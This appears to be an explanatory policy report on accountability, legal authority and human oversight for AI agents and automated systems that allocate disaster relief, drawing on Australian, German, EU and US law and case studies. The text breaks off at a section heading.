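# Accountability and human oversight when AI agents allocate disaster relief

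## Relief allocation, agentic systems and accountability

Relief allocation means deciding which places, households or people receive scarce supplies, services or money after a disaster, how much they receive and in what order. Governments, charities and volunteers share this work, and software already helps with parts of it. Agentic systems, or agents, are a newer kind of software that could do much more of it. An agent is built on an AI model and pursues a goal over several steps. It acts through tools, for example by placing an order or dispatching a truck, without a person approving each step.

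The deploying authority is the public body that uses such a system and in whose name the system acts. A supplier is a company that provides the model, the agent or the software around it. When an authority hands part of its relief work to an agent, officials need a way to keep control of the agent, and courts, auditors and flooded households need a way to find out whether the officials did.

### One relief operation

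Suppose a river floods two towns overnight, and the regional government has enough bottled water for about half the people who need it.

Officials first collect satellite and aerial images, field reports and calls for help to work out which streets are flooded and what people lack. Software can classify building damage from images faster than inspectors can on foot. A person still decides whether the information is good enough to act on and what counts as a need. For example, images of roofs don't show that houses that didn't flood have no running water because a pumping station lost power.

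Officials then compare the needs with the stock and rank the needs, deciding whether the hospital, the larger town, or the neighbourhood furthest from an open shop comes first. The objective, weights and limits behind that ranking make up the allocation rule, whether or not anyone has written it down.

Dispatch commits supplies and vehicles based on the ranking. Logistics staff reserve stock, assign vehicles and choose routes, and someone with authority over the warehouse releases the goods. Once a truck is on its way to one town, it is unavailable to another for hours.

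Days later, allocation shifts from places to households. People apply for cash, temporary housing or repairs. Caseworkers check identity, residence and damage, apply each programme's conditions, and refer applicants who do not qualify elsewhere. In the United States, one family may deal with the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the Small Business Administration, a state programme and several charities.

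Some of these decisions will be wrong. A family that should have received help may get none (an exclusion error), another may receive the same payment twice, or a convoy may reach a town that already has water. Officials then redirect supplies, reopen files, hear appeals and recover money. How much they can repair depends on the type of aid. An authority can pay a missed grant late, but a late delivery of drinking water does not make up for the time people went without it.

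*AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, surveys the AI products on offer to American emergency managers. It divides their work into 45 task areas, five of which roughly correspond to the operation above.

| Stage | Task area in the survey | AI products | What the products mostly do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Needs assessment | Initial damage and impact assessment | 209 | Sort images into damage classes |
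| Ranking of calls for help | Assistance requests intake, triage and dispatch | 96 | Transcribe, translate and summarise for human call-takers |
| Ranking and dispatch of supplies | Resource request, allocation and logistics | 118 | Track goods and vehicles, compute where to send them |
| Distribution at shelters | Shelter, mass care and human services | 25 | Answer questions, match donations to needs |
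| Individual eligibility | Individual and household assistance and case management | 64 | Guide survivors to programmes, match them with assistance |

One product can appear in several rows, so the numbers do not add up to a total. The most products are available for interpreting images, and the fewest for work in which a worker deals directly with a survivor. Jensen and colleagues also found few recovery products that help people decide on, coordinate or carry out the work. Most case-management products track a survivor's dealings with one organisation but not with the rest of the network. The researchers describe the products as supporting the people who produce the outcomes, so a human still decides at each of these stages, often while viewing a machine-generated image or score.

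### Four kinds of system

The word "AI" covers software that leaves officials with very different degrees of control. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI systems into hand-coded, glass-box, black-box, general-purpose and agentic classes, according to what each makes possible or rules out for officials and citizens. Glass-box and black-box systems both derive their rules from data, but an expert can inspect the resulting rules only in glass-box systems. An account of a relief operation can group these two classes as predictive models, which leaves four kinds of system.

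A fixed-rule system applies conditions that people wrote into code. After the flood, it might pay a set sum to every registered household inside a mapped flood line. The same facts always give the same result, and a reader of the code can trace why, but the result can still be wrong. Rystrøm and colleagues discuss American benefits platforms such as Florida's ACCESS and Texas's TIERS, whose failures typically came from wrongly coded rules or from policy that the software distorted. A correctly coded rule can also do harm. In their example, a rule that refuses benefits after six months of continuous unemployment may exclude women on maternity leave. A relief rule that demands proof of ownership would similarly shut out tenants.

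A predictive model uses patterns in past data to estimate things such as how badly a roof is damaged or how much water a district will need tomorrow. Its output is a number or a category. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania, which scores the risk of child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20, is fairly easy to interpret because auditors can read the weight of each variable. They can't do this with a neural network that classifies satellite images, so they have to test how it behaves. Researchers have also tried predictive models on allocation itself. *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (Domfeh and Dancy, 2025), a review of 51 studies, describes a model that Afkhamiaghda and Elwakil proposed for allocating temporary housing, based partly on socio-demographic data.

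Current chatbots are conversational interfaces to general-purpose language models, usually trained by an outside company. They produce text, such as advice to a survivor on which programme to try or a draft situation report for an official. The text can be fluent but wrong. For example, New York City's MyCity chatbot suggested to business owners that they could legally take a cut of their workers' tips. Rystrøm and colleagues attribute this error to insufficient testing on the local task. An authority that deploys a chatbot also has little chance to inspect how the supplier trained the model.

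An agent is a model of this kind with tools and a loop added. It calls a tool, receives the result and chooses the next call, continuing until it reaches its goal or something stops it. In the flood, an agent could query the damage map, look up the stock, reserve pallets, book trucks, update the register of requests and text households. Rystrøm and colleagues cite Estonia's Bürokratt as an early government example. It began as a hand-coded chatbot, and Estonia is upgrading it so that a language model can answer citizens by querying the state's data infrastructure.

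Real products combine these kinds of system. An agent may take a damage score from a predictive model and send a payment through a fixed-rule system. For oversight, it matters most whether any part can commit goods or money before a person has reviewed the decision.

### Why reviewing each output fails with an agent

Fixed-rule systems, predictive models and chatbots produce a determination, a score or an answer and then stop. An authority can therefore have an official check that output before it takes effect. Officials do not always do this fully. Caseworkers on the American benefits platforms often reviewed only a sample before the outputs became final.

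If an agent handles the flood response, it might rely on a damage map that wrongly shows the eastern town as lightly hit. It then reserves all the available water for the western town, releases the haulier standing by in the east, and marks the eastern requests as deferred in a register. A charity's software also reads that register, so the charity's volunteers drive west. The dispatch list looks sensible to an official who opens it an hour later, because each entry follows from the one before. But the agent relied on a wrong map, and the error has already affected a warehouse, a haulier and a charity.

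Rystrøm and colleagues argue that findings about chatbots, where a person can review each output, do not transfer to agents that act across system boundaries without review of each step. Overseers of these agents have to watch a process while it runs, and responsibility has to be assigned for a course of action that may contain no single moment of decision. Rystrøm and colleagues infer this from how agents work and did not run an experiment on overseers.

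An authority could require approval of every step in a ten-step operation, but the software would then no longer be an agent in the sense used here, and most of the staff time the authority hoped to save would go into approvals. Requiring approval only for steps that commit stock or money would be better. A person would then have reviewed the reservation of water, but not the change in the register, which looks like bookkeeping and misdirected the charity. Approval of selected steps therefore helps only to the extent that someone has worked out in advance which steps have consequences outside the authority's own system.

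### Accountability, liability and transparency

How well an authority controls an agent does not determine whether it answers to anyone for what the agent does, so accountability needs its own definition. The Dutch scholar Mark Bovens proposed a widely used one in his 2007 article *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. He defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has an obligation to explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

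In the flood, the actor might be the director of the regional relief office, and the forum might be a court, a parliamentary committee, an audit office, an ombudsman or the affected public. Using Bovens's definition, an outsider can check whether the director has to explain why the eastern town got no water, whether the forum can question her and judge her answer, and whether she could face consequences. If the audit office receives an annual report but has no power to ask questions about it, the accountability relationship is incomplete.

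An AI agent is poorly suited to be the actor in this definition. It can generate text that reads like a justification, but no forum can dismiss it, fine it or vote it out of office. The text is also an unreliable account, because a language model's explanation is not guaranteed to reflect the actual basis of a decision, as Rystrøm and colleagues point out. Citing Bovens, they say that a specific public actor must be able to answer for public action. They list the official who relied on the system, the agency that deployed it and the vendor that built it as candidates.

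Legal liability is narrower than accountability. It is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty, as determined by a court or a settlement. Liability is one of the consequences an actor may face, but accountability and liability can each exist without the other. A minister may lose office over a water distribution that broke no law, and an insurer may pay an injured resident without anyone explaining to a forum what went wrong.

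Transparency means making information public, such as code, data and a list of deliveries. An accountability forum needs this information, but publishing it does not oblige anyone to answer questions about it. Bovens distinguishes transparency from accountability because transparency need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. For example, an authority could publish an agent's entire activity log without giving a family left without water anyone to ask about it.

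### Approval, monitoring and review

Human oversight of a system takes different forms depending on when the person comes in.

With approval before action, the software prepares a step or a plan, and nothing takes effect until a named person authorises it. This gives people the most control over irreversible actions, such as sending the last trucks. It takes time, and it helps little if the approver has no time to think. People tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it (automation bias), and time pressure seems to make this worse. Domfeh and Dancy report an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which participants given 10 seconds disagreed with wrong AI predictions 48% of the time, and those given 25 seconds did so 67% of the time.

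Under monitoring with power to stop, the software acts on its own while an overseer watches and can halt it, narrow its permissions or reverse what it did. Rystrøm and colleagues call this runtime oversight and regard it as the capacity that agents newly require. It depends on the overseer noticing trouble early enough and on the stop taking effect in the physical world, because halting the software does not recall a truck whose driver already has the order.

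In an after-the-fact review, people examine completed actions, correct what they can and change the system or its instructions. They can notice patterns that aren't visible in any single case, such as a district that got fewer deliveries every day for a week, but only after the residents have been affected.

An authority can combine these forms, for instance by requiring approval for large releases of stock, monitoring the rerouting of vehicles and reviewing the whole operation a month later. None of them amounts to accountability by itself. The duty officer who can stop the agent is an overseer, normally employed by the deploying authority, while the audit office that later asks why she did not stop it is an accountability forum.

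### What is in use in late 2026

Jensen and colleagues identified 1,179 products from 717 companies between October 2025 and March 2026. About half were built for emergency management or have documented use in it, and most of the rest are general software that an agency might adapt. Most of the products for resource allocation and logistics are commercial fleet and supply-chain tools. The survey relies on public information, much of it from the companies, and the researchers did not observe which products agencies use or how well those products work.

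Actual use appears much more limited. Jensen and colleagues cite 2025 surveys of emergency offices in which 39% of rural, suburban, county and small-population offices said they could not get access to AI. Local offices serving more than 500,000 residents were over twice as likely to have access as those serving fewer than 50,000. Only 3% of state offices provided AI resources to local or tribal ones. There are also practical obstacles, since about 62% of the products need technical integration with existing systems and most stop working when connectivity fails, which can happen on the first night of a flood.

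Agencies also tend to connect old systems instead of replacing them. Daftari (2026) reports in *As disaster costs rise, tech firms target emergency response* that rebuilding parts of FEMA's crisis management system was estimated to cost $16 million to $25 million and take 24 to 36 months. FEMA chose a cloud service from the company Juvare. An AI agent allocating relief would probably have to work across such inherited systems, several of them controlled by suppliers.

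One system already in use clearly supports human decisions. After Hurricane Helene, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used its battlefield decision-support software to map road closures, cellular outages and supply needs for FEMA, according to Primer's *Beyond the Battlefield*, an article on a software supplier's website. The closest case to an agent that allocates relief is an AI agent that helped the nonprofit Good360 place donated goods during the Los Angeles fires of January 2025. The software company Salesforce describes it in *AI*, a promotional article about disaster management. Good360's disaster team of two had previously matched products to people by sorting through spreadsheets. Both accounts are suppliers' claims, not independent evaluations.

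Public pilots of relief agents are harder to find. Jensen and colleagues still list it as an open research question whether large language models can effectively support emergency-management tasks, and want the answer to inform pilot projects. Bürokratt is a live government project, but it answers citizens' queries and does not distribute relief.

Research prototypes go further than current practice. Domfeh and Dancy describe DisasterResponseGPT, a language model with built-in response guidelines that drafts several action plans within seconds for a human to validate. A research poster by Wang (2026) presents a multi-agent pipeline that screens neighbourhoods for eligibility under federal programmes and answers household questions at intake. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *EMOTR Summary Report* profiles technologies for emergency management, including autonomous systems and standards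 for describing agents.

Suppliers have also announced products that they have not finished. Ready2Go is developing a platform on which residents would register medical and mobility needs in advance and AI tools would help match requests with resources. Leidos and NVIDIA are working on a network of agents for emergency command, and SustainabilityHQ's *Agentic AI Aims to Cut Down Emergency Response Time When Disasters Strike* describes these agents as creating courses of action "for human approval". Mary Jo Flynn-Nevins, an officer of the US Council of the International Association of Emergency Managers, warned in Daftari's article that vendors often demonstrate their products on controlled scenarios and clean data. The field's sponsors also state modest aims. In *AI for Disasters and Emergencies* (2026), AIDE, an initiative of the Markle Foundation with RAND and Aspen Digital, hopes that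 AI will relieve staff of administrative work and free them for tasks that only people can do.

None of these cases shows a government letting an agent commit relief stocks or money without a person's approval. But there are few cases, suppliers wrote several of the accounts, and an authority could have allowed this without publicizing it.

Academic research offers little help so far. Rystrøm and colleagues examined 91 of the most-cited papers on AI in public administration and digital government from 2019 to 2025, and none studied an agentic system. Nineteen studied black-box models, 11 studied general-purpose systems, and 50 gave too little detail to tell what kind of system they had studied. The sample favours papers that have had time to collect citations, so it may have missed recent work on agents. Officials who read about accountability for AI in government will still mostly find research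 on scoring models or unspecified systems. Those findings need to be checked against how an agent works before anyone applies them to relief.

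## Establish the legal authority for automated relief decisions

Officials who want to use an agent in relief work first need to know whether the law lets software make relief decisions. Statutes usually give a power to an officeholder, such as a minister or the head of a department, who can delegate it to staff. Software holds no office, so a lawyer has to find a provision that lets a program act in the officeholder's place, then check whether a program can apply the conditions for the decision.

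Australian social security law has a broad provision of the first kind, section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999. According to *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), an investigation by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, it lets the secretary of the responsible department arrange for computer programs to make decisions, which the law treats as the secretary's own. But section 6A does not change the conditions for each payment. Parliament rewrote the conditions in two Australian cases, in one so that a program could apply them and in the other without anyone changing the program.

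### Facts, satisfaction and discretion

Two disaster payments in the Social Security Act 1991 (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024) show why the wording matters. The Disaster Recovery Payment is a lump sum, and one condition is that the claimant is at least 16 or already receives a social security payment. The Disaster Recovery Allowance provides 13 weeks of support to people who lost income, but only if "the Secretary is satisfied" that the loss was a direct result of the disaster.

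A program can check age against a date of birth, and a court can later check the same date. But when the law requires a decision-maker to be satisfied that a disaster caused a loss of income, someone has to reach that conclusion from evidence. Suppose a casual farm worker loses her shifts after a flood, but her employer had already begun cutting hours. An official can read her payslips, call the employer and form a view about the cause. A programmer could substitute a proxy, such as a 30% fall in income after the flood date. The proxy would be quick and consistent, but it would ignore the cause of the fall. Some people whose hours were shrinking anyway would receive relief, while others who lost less than 30% because of the flood would not.

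Discretionary decisions are harder still to automate. Where a statute provides that an official "may" pay or "may" cancel, the official must consider whether to do so, and can decline even if the claimant meets every condition. A program that gives everyone the same result skips that step. In its guidance, the Ombudsman advises agencies to get independent external legal advice before automating discretions, because Australian courts have not clearly settled whether a person must exercise every discretion.

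### The Disaster Recovery Payment before 2023

The Australian Government Disaster Recovery Payment is $1,000 for each eligible adult and $400 for each eligible child, with no means test. Services Australia, the federal agency that delivers benefits, pays it. According to the Guides to Social Policy Law's *Australian Government Disaster Recovery Payment (AGDRP)*, a manual for benefit staff, the Minister for Emergency Management declares a major disaster after considering how many people it affected and how unusual it was. The Minister also defines who counts as "adversely affected" by that disaster. Staff cannot pay anyone until both ministerial instruments are in place, according to the same manual's *3.7.3.10 Qualification for AGDRP*.

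The claimant then had to meet the age condition, be adversely affected, and belong to an eligible group. The manual lists Australian residents, holders of a visa used mainly by New Zealanders, and citizens living abroad whom the Minister had included.

Deciding whether someone is a resident under this Act takes judgement. Section 7 requires the decision-maker to consider the person's accommodation, family, work, assets and travel, and anything else that bears on whether the person intends to stay. Staff used a shortcut. According to Hansard (2023), the opposition MP David Littleproud told Parliament that the accepted minimum had been 13 of the last 19 weeks in Australia. Payments for a child also took judgement, because they went to the "principal carer". Staff had to establish who was legally responsible for the child's day-to-day care and whether the child was in that person's care.

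These assessments took time when a disaster produced thousands of claims at once. Littleproud cited evidence that Services Australia processed more than 160,000 emergency claims and paid over $105 million to more than 105,000 people in the 12 months to May 2023. Templeman (2023), a government MP whose electorate had several fires and floods, told Parliament that staff were processing many of the claims largely by hand.

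Some errors were factual and involved no judgement. In *Speech*, Phillips (2023) described a constituent whose claim Services Australia rejected after the 2019–20 bushfires on the grounds that there had been no fire in her area. Her town was in the declared area of Shoalhaven, but the claims process did not recognise the town's name as part of it. Phillips's office got the mistake fixed. Phillips did not say whether a person or a program refused the claim.

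The declared area included the woman's home, so her legal position was simple. The error arose in converting the declaration into a list of place names. Ministers typically declare local government areas, such as the City of Moreton Bay in a 2024 determination for flooding (Federal Register of Legislation, *Explanatory Statement*, 2024). Residents tend to write the name of their town instead. An objective legal condition can therefore still produce a wrong refusal if someone leaves a town off the list.

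### What the 2023 Act changed

The Australian government responded to slow claims by adding conditions that a computer could check. It introduced the *Social Security Amendment (Australian Government Disaster Recovery Payment) Bill 2023* on 6 September 2023, and both houses had passed it by 14 September (Parliament of Australia, 2023). Nobody circulated an amendment. Supporters urged speed, with the next high-risk weather season due to start on 1 October.

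The Act lets the Minister set a period of presence in Australia as an alternative to residence for Australian citizens, permanent visa holders and a protected class of New Zealand visa holders. As Minister, Watt (2023) set this period in *Social Security (AGDRP Qualification) Determination 2023*. The claimant must have spent at least 13 weeks in Australia, in one stretch or several, during the 19 weeks ending on the day the Minister declares the disaster. A program can count these days from travel records without assessing where the claimant's family lives or whether she intends to stay.

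The Act also added ways to establish who cares for a child. One applies if the claimant already receives another social security payment and counts as the child's principal carer for that payment. Another relies on family tax benefit, a payment to parents, and applies only if the child is under 16 and the claimant has no shared-care percentage. Both use a decision the government has already made and recorded.

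Under the automated route Phillips described, the applicant enters her details online and a computer checks them against business rules. If the details pass, she gets her money, ideally within days. If they fail, an official assesses the claim by hand, using the discretionary criteria. Templeman promised that no claim would be rejected through automation. Neither MP estimated how many claims would pass.

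Parliament therefore kept the old discretion, but removed an official's judgement about residence from claims that pass the new test. If a citizen has spent 14 of the last 19 weeks in Australia but really lives abroad, the program can pay her even though an official weighing her circumstances might have refused. For a single payment of $1,000 after a flood, many people would accept that error in return for speed. The Act also gave legal force to a test that staff had been using as a working rule. Before 2023, an official who refused everyone below 13 weeks without considering anything else risked ignoring factors the statute required her to consider.

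People with complicated circumstances gain least. A father who shares care after a separation can't use the family tax benefit route, so unless he fits another one, he has to wait for an official to assess his claim. He will wait less than before only if Services Australia moves the freed staff to the manual queue.

Other parts of the payment still require judgement. For severe weather in Queensland in 2025, federal minister Katy Gallagher listed "major damage" to a home among the conditions. A program can match an address with a declared area, but someone has to define major damage and decide what evidence proves it. Claimants who miss the six-month deadline can ask for an exception in special circumstances, and a person has to consider their reasons.

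Templeman's promise has weaker legal force than the new conditions. The Act's provisions on the payment do not ban automatic refusals, so an official relying on that safeguard would need to find it in the agency's rules and in the software. Paying too readily is also risky, because if someone who does not qualify is paid, the Act lets the government treat the money as a debt and recover it in court. The ordinary review provisions do not apply to decisions under that division. The secretary must publish the number and total of such payments, so an auditor can at least see how often the government paid without legal power.

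### The 964 cancelled payments

Australia's unemployment system shows what can happen when a legislature adds discretion but an agency keeps its old software. Job seekers must complete tasks such as attending appointments and applying for jobs. Those who repeatedly fail to do so enter a penalty zone, where a third failure can end their income support. If it does, they wait four weeks and reapply.

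Until April 2022, an official at Services Australia decided whether a job seeker had a reasonable excuse for a compliance failure. If the official found none, the statute required the secretary to cancel the payment. The official recorded the failure, and the computer then cancelled the payment automatically.

Parliament then changed "must" to "may". An official who found no reasonable excuse now had to consider the person's circumstances and decide whether cancellation was appropriate. The government's explanatory papers gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later that day. But nobody changed the software or the procedure, so the computer kept cancelling payments as soon as officials recorded a failure.

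The Ombudsman found that this affected 964 job seekers before the department's secretary paused the cancellations in July 2024, and concluded that the agencies had acted contrary to law. This conclusion is an oversight body's formal opinion, not a court judgment, but the statute's wording strongly supports it. Another 45 people lost payments automatically under a different section after the pause.

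Although an official took part in each of the 964 decisions, the official decided only whether there was an excuse, and nobody decided whether to cancel. A relief authority could make the same mistake if a caseworker confirms a family's damage and the software treats that confirmation as a final decision on the grant.

The department explained that its policy staff believed the amendment merely reflected existing practice and assumed that the lawyers understood the automation. The lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood the new discretion, and said they had never designed the discretion to support automated decisions. The Ombudsman recommended that departments consult the agencies that run the systems while drafting legislation. This consultation may be even more important for relief software than for unemployment software, because relief software can sit unused between disasters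 while a legislature amends the law behind it.

Parliament had also required the secretary to make a Digital Protections Framework, with rules on matters such as natural justice, bias and privacy in digital employment services. More than three years later, the secretary still had not made one. The department said it was waiting for a government-wide approach to automated decisions, but the Ombudsman did not accept this as a reason for such a long delay.

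Both Australian cases involved fixed-rule software. The disaster payment is the better model for relief because its automated route can only help a claimant, as long as the agency keeps Templeman's promise. In the unemployment system, the automated step took away money that people needed for food and rent.

### The 2026 disputes over disability care and a general law

The debate is now about decisions that depend much more on individual circumstances. Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support such as personal care. *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (Chaney, 2026), a policy paper by an independent member of parliament, describes a planned tool for the scheme. An assessor would examine a person and enter the results, and the tool would calculate and set the person's support package.

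Based on available reporting, Chaney writes that no human could change that outcome. A reviewer could only reassess the person and run the program again, and an appeal tribunal could only order the department to do the same. She notes that the tool may use fixed rules rather than AI. The objection would still apply, because entering a person's needs a second time won't help if they don't fit the program's categories.

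Such a design also depends heavily on the assessment. Carers Australia (2026) objected that the draft planning rules did not treat carers as integral to the assessment, although carers often know how much unpaid support a person needs and receives. If the assessor misses that information and the program's result is final, nobody can use judgement to correct the omission.

A similar tool was already in use for aged care. Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) claims that for most of a year an algorithm made the final decisions on older people's funding, until complaints, an Ombudsman investigation and pressure in the Senate led the government to allow corrections. The change covers only results that are "clearly incorrect". Chaney has taken a side in this dispute, and the government may describe the tool differently.

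Chaney introduced her private member's bill on 7 September 2026, without government sponsorship. It would require agencies to disclose automated decisions, give people a fast review, and ensure that a human can override the system in high-risk cases. Australia had no general statute of this kind, although a royal commission had recommended one in 2023 after Robodebt, an unlawful scheme that calculated welfare debts automatically. The government's AI policy is mandatory for agencies but doesn't have the force of a statute and, as Chaney points out, doesn't cover non-AI software. The policy therefore probably wouldn't apply to rule-based checking of disaster claims.

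In her paper, she gives cancelling a benefit as an example of a high-risk use and accepts that some low-risk uses may not need review rights. An automatic relief payment could plausibly count as low-risk and an automatic refusal as high-risk, even if the same program produced both.

New Zealand's government has taken a more permissive approach. Crimp's *Govt pushing law change to allow AI to make benefit decisions* describes a bill that would let the welfare ministry approve automated systems to make any decision about benefits, where existing law allowed only targeted use. Parliament debated the bill under urgency, which skips the committee stage where the public can comment. A provision this wide would give approved systems the legal authority to decide, but officials would still have to work out how a system could exercise any judgement the benefit rules require.

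### Germany's rule on fully automated decisions

Section 35a of Germany's federal Administrative Procedure Act allows a public authority to issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An administrative act is a binding ruling on an individual case, such as a letter that grants or refuses aid. A margin of assessment is room to make an evaluation that courts only partly review.

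In the Australian examples, this rule could allow a program to count the 91 days if a statute authorised automation. It would rule out automatic cancellation where the law provides that the authority "may" cancel. The rule covers fixed-rule programs as well as AI because the test depends on the decision, not the technology.

A separate provision for social benefits, section 31a of Book X of the Social Code, permits full automation where there is no reason for an official to handle the case individually. The authority must also consider relevant facts that the claimant has reported but the automatic process would not pick up. A tenant who writes in a free-text box that her landlord holds the only proof of her address would have a good argument that a person should read what she wrote.

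The law that creates a relief grant determines which provision governs it. Germany's federal states (Länder) are mainly responsible for disaster response, so officials also have to check their own state's procedure law. Section 35a does not prevent software from preparing a decision, provided an official really makes it, so it offers little protection against an official who accepts every recommendation without thinking.

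### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems but does not give an authority the power to automate a decision, so that power has to come from other law. EU data protection law also restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. One exception is for decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards.

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, which carry strict duties. Two entries matter most in disaster relief. The first covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential public assistance benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. An AI system that decides household grants would normally fall under this entry. The second covers systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, or that dispatch emergency first response services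 or set their priority. This would normally include a system that ranks calls from flooded houses.

The Act's definition of AI is not meant to include systems that only execute rules written by people, so a simple payment program may fall outside the Act. A listed use can also be exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for example because the system performs a narrow procedural or preparatory task. Software that translates a call for a human call-taker might qualify for this exemption, but a system that profiles people would not.

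Article 14 requires the supplier to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The deploying authority must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements do not oblige a person to approve every grant or dispatch in advance.

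In emergencies, Article 46 of the Act also lets a national market surveillance authority permit a high-risk system before the usual conformity assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as protecting life and health. The surveillance authority can grant permission only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements, including human oversight. In a duly justified urgent case, civil protection authorities can start using a system first and request permission during or after its use, without undue delay. If the surveillance authority refuses, they must stop using the system immediately and discard the results.

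These high-risk duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the Omnibus postponed the Annex III duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. An authority that deploys a relief agent before December 2027 could write the Article 14 requirements into its contract to avoid having to redesign the system or renegotiate later.

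### The American memorandum and its waivers

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21 on federal agencies' use of AI. It binds agencies such as FEMA, but not states, counties or charities. Like the EU AI Act, it sets conditions for using AI, but the authority to make relief decisions must come from other laws. FEMA's authority to aid households comes from the Stafford Act, which says the President "may" provide that aid.

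Under the memorandum, AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests, including access to critical government services and human health and safety. Agencies had until April 2026 to apply minimum practices to high-impact AI. These practices include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, ongoing monitoring, trained operators, human oversight and a way to appeal.

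An agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of these practices for a particular system. The officer must determine in writing, after a risk assessment specific to the system and its context, that compliance would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical agency operations. The agency reports the waiver to OMB and publishes a summary.

A hurricane would give an agency an obvious argument on the second ground because, for example, human review of every food delivery might delay the food. The weakness is that the agency that wants to use the system also decides on the exemption, whereas the EU leaves that decision to a surveillance authority, even if the decision sometimes comes late. OMB and the public learn about an American waiver after the agency grants it. Congress or an inspector general could still object, but probably not during the first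 days of the response.

### Which relief tasks the rules cover

The three sets of rules cover different parts of the same operation. Some classifications below are judgements about how the rules would apply, since courts and regulators have not ruled on an AI agent that allocates relief.

| Relief task | German rule on automated acts | EU AI Act, once the duties apply | M-25-21, federal agencies only |
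| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Granting or refusing household aid | Covered | High-risk if AI assesses eligibility or decides the grant | High-impact if the AI output is a principal basis |
| Assigning shelter places | Covered if the authority issues a ruling to a person | Probably high-risk as essential assistance | Probably high-impact |
| Ranking emergency calls and sending rescuers | Usually outside, because sending help is a physical action | High-risk | Probably high-impact |
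| Classifying damage from images | Outside unless the result itself settles a claim | Depends on whether it feeds a listed use | Depends on how much a decision relies on it |
| Moving bulk supplies between depots | Usually outside, because it is an internal measure | Probably outside | Possibly high-impact if health or safety depends on it |

Bulk supplies are the hardest case. When an agent moves bottled water from an eastern depot to a western one, it can determine which town has drinking water the next morning. But it doesn't rule on anyone's claim or assess anyone's eligibility, and it doesn't dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid, although a regulator might treat an urgent water convoy as a first response service. Residents of the eastern town may never learn that a decision was made, whereas someone who applies for $1,000 gets a decision she can contest.

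M-25-21 comes closest to covering the transfer because its test is based on effects. An agency could still argue that the agent's recommendation was only one of several inputs and so not a principal basis for the decision.

General law still applies to the transfer of relief stock. An officer has the power to release the stock under emergency, budget or procurement rules, and duties of equal treatment may limit how she uses it. If an AI agent will act under that power, the authority should give it written permission before the disaster, naming the officer, the depots and the quantity the agent may move without approval. Otherwise, the only evidence that the agent was permitted to act may be a login that lets it place the order.

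## Name who answers for each decision

A written permission to move relief stock names the officer whose powers the agent is using. But other people set the agent's priorities, chose its data, watched it overnight or sold it to the authority. If water goes to the wrong town, each of them can blame someone else, often truthfully. An authority can make that harder by drawing up a responsibility table before it deploys the agent.

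### Building the table

Officials start by listing the decisions, including ones that look technical, such as which damage map the agent uses and how much stock it may reserve. For each decision, they write down who sets the aim, who configures the agent, who can stop it, who explains the result and to which forum, and what consequences can follow.

Four people have different responsibilities for the decision to send all the available water to the western town. The regional minister set the aim, perhaps to serve urgent medical needs first. The technical team's leader chose the damage map. The duty officer could have stopped the reservation. The director of the relief office must explain the result to the audit office, and to a court if an eastern resident sues. The consequences could range from a critical audit to the director's dismissal.

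Once officials have done this for every decision, they can sort the entries by role, as the table below does for the flood. Local law would change some of the forums and consequences.

| Role | Answers for | Power to stop | Must be able to explain | Main forum | Possible consequences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minister | Setting the aim and the order of needs | Withdraw permission to use the agent | Why some places or groups wait longer | Parliament | Censure, loss of office |
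| Agency head | Deploying the agent, its limits and its staffing | Suspend the agent everywhere | Why the agent was fit for use | Audit office, ombudsman, court | Court order against the agency, discipline, dismissal |
| Incident commander | Adapting priorities to this disaster and releasing stock | Halt dispatch, recall vehicles | What she knew when she released the stock | Agency head, later inquiry | Removal from command, discipline |
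| Overseer | Approving or watching specified steps | Stop the agent during her shift | What she saw and did | Incident commander, later inquiry | Retraining, discipline for neglect |
| Technical team leader | Configuring the agent's settings, data and tools | Cut off a tool, restore an earlier version | How the settings carry out the aim | Agency head, audit office | Discipline for neglect |
| Supplier | The product and any changes to it | Withdraw a faulty version after telling the authority | What changed, and which faults it knew about | The authority, court, regulator | Damages, fines, loss of the contract |

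In the working version, each role needs a person's name, or a post with a roster showing who holds it at any hour. "The operations team" is not enough, because an auditor needs to be able to ask a specific person what they knew at the time. The authority should then test the entries by checking that the duty officer's stop control works and that she can see the information she needs to use it. If either check fails, the agent shouldn't have that decision yet.

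Residents and auditors also need to know that the agent exists. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that only four of the 23 agencies in the Australian information commissioner's October 2025 review, all with legal authority to automate decisions, disclosed that they did so. One agency declared that it did not use AI without human oversight, while its online portal calculated fees automatically. Both may be true, but a reader of the declaration would not learn about the portal. Publishing the responsibility table, with job titles in place of junior employees' names, would avoid this omission.

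### Many hands

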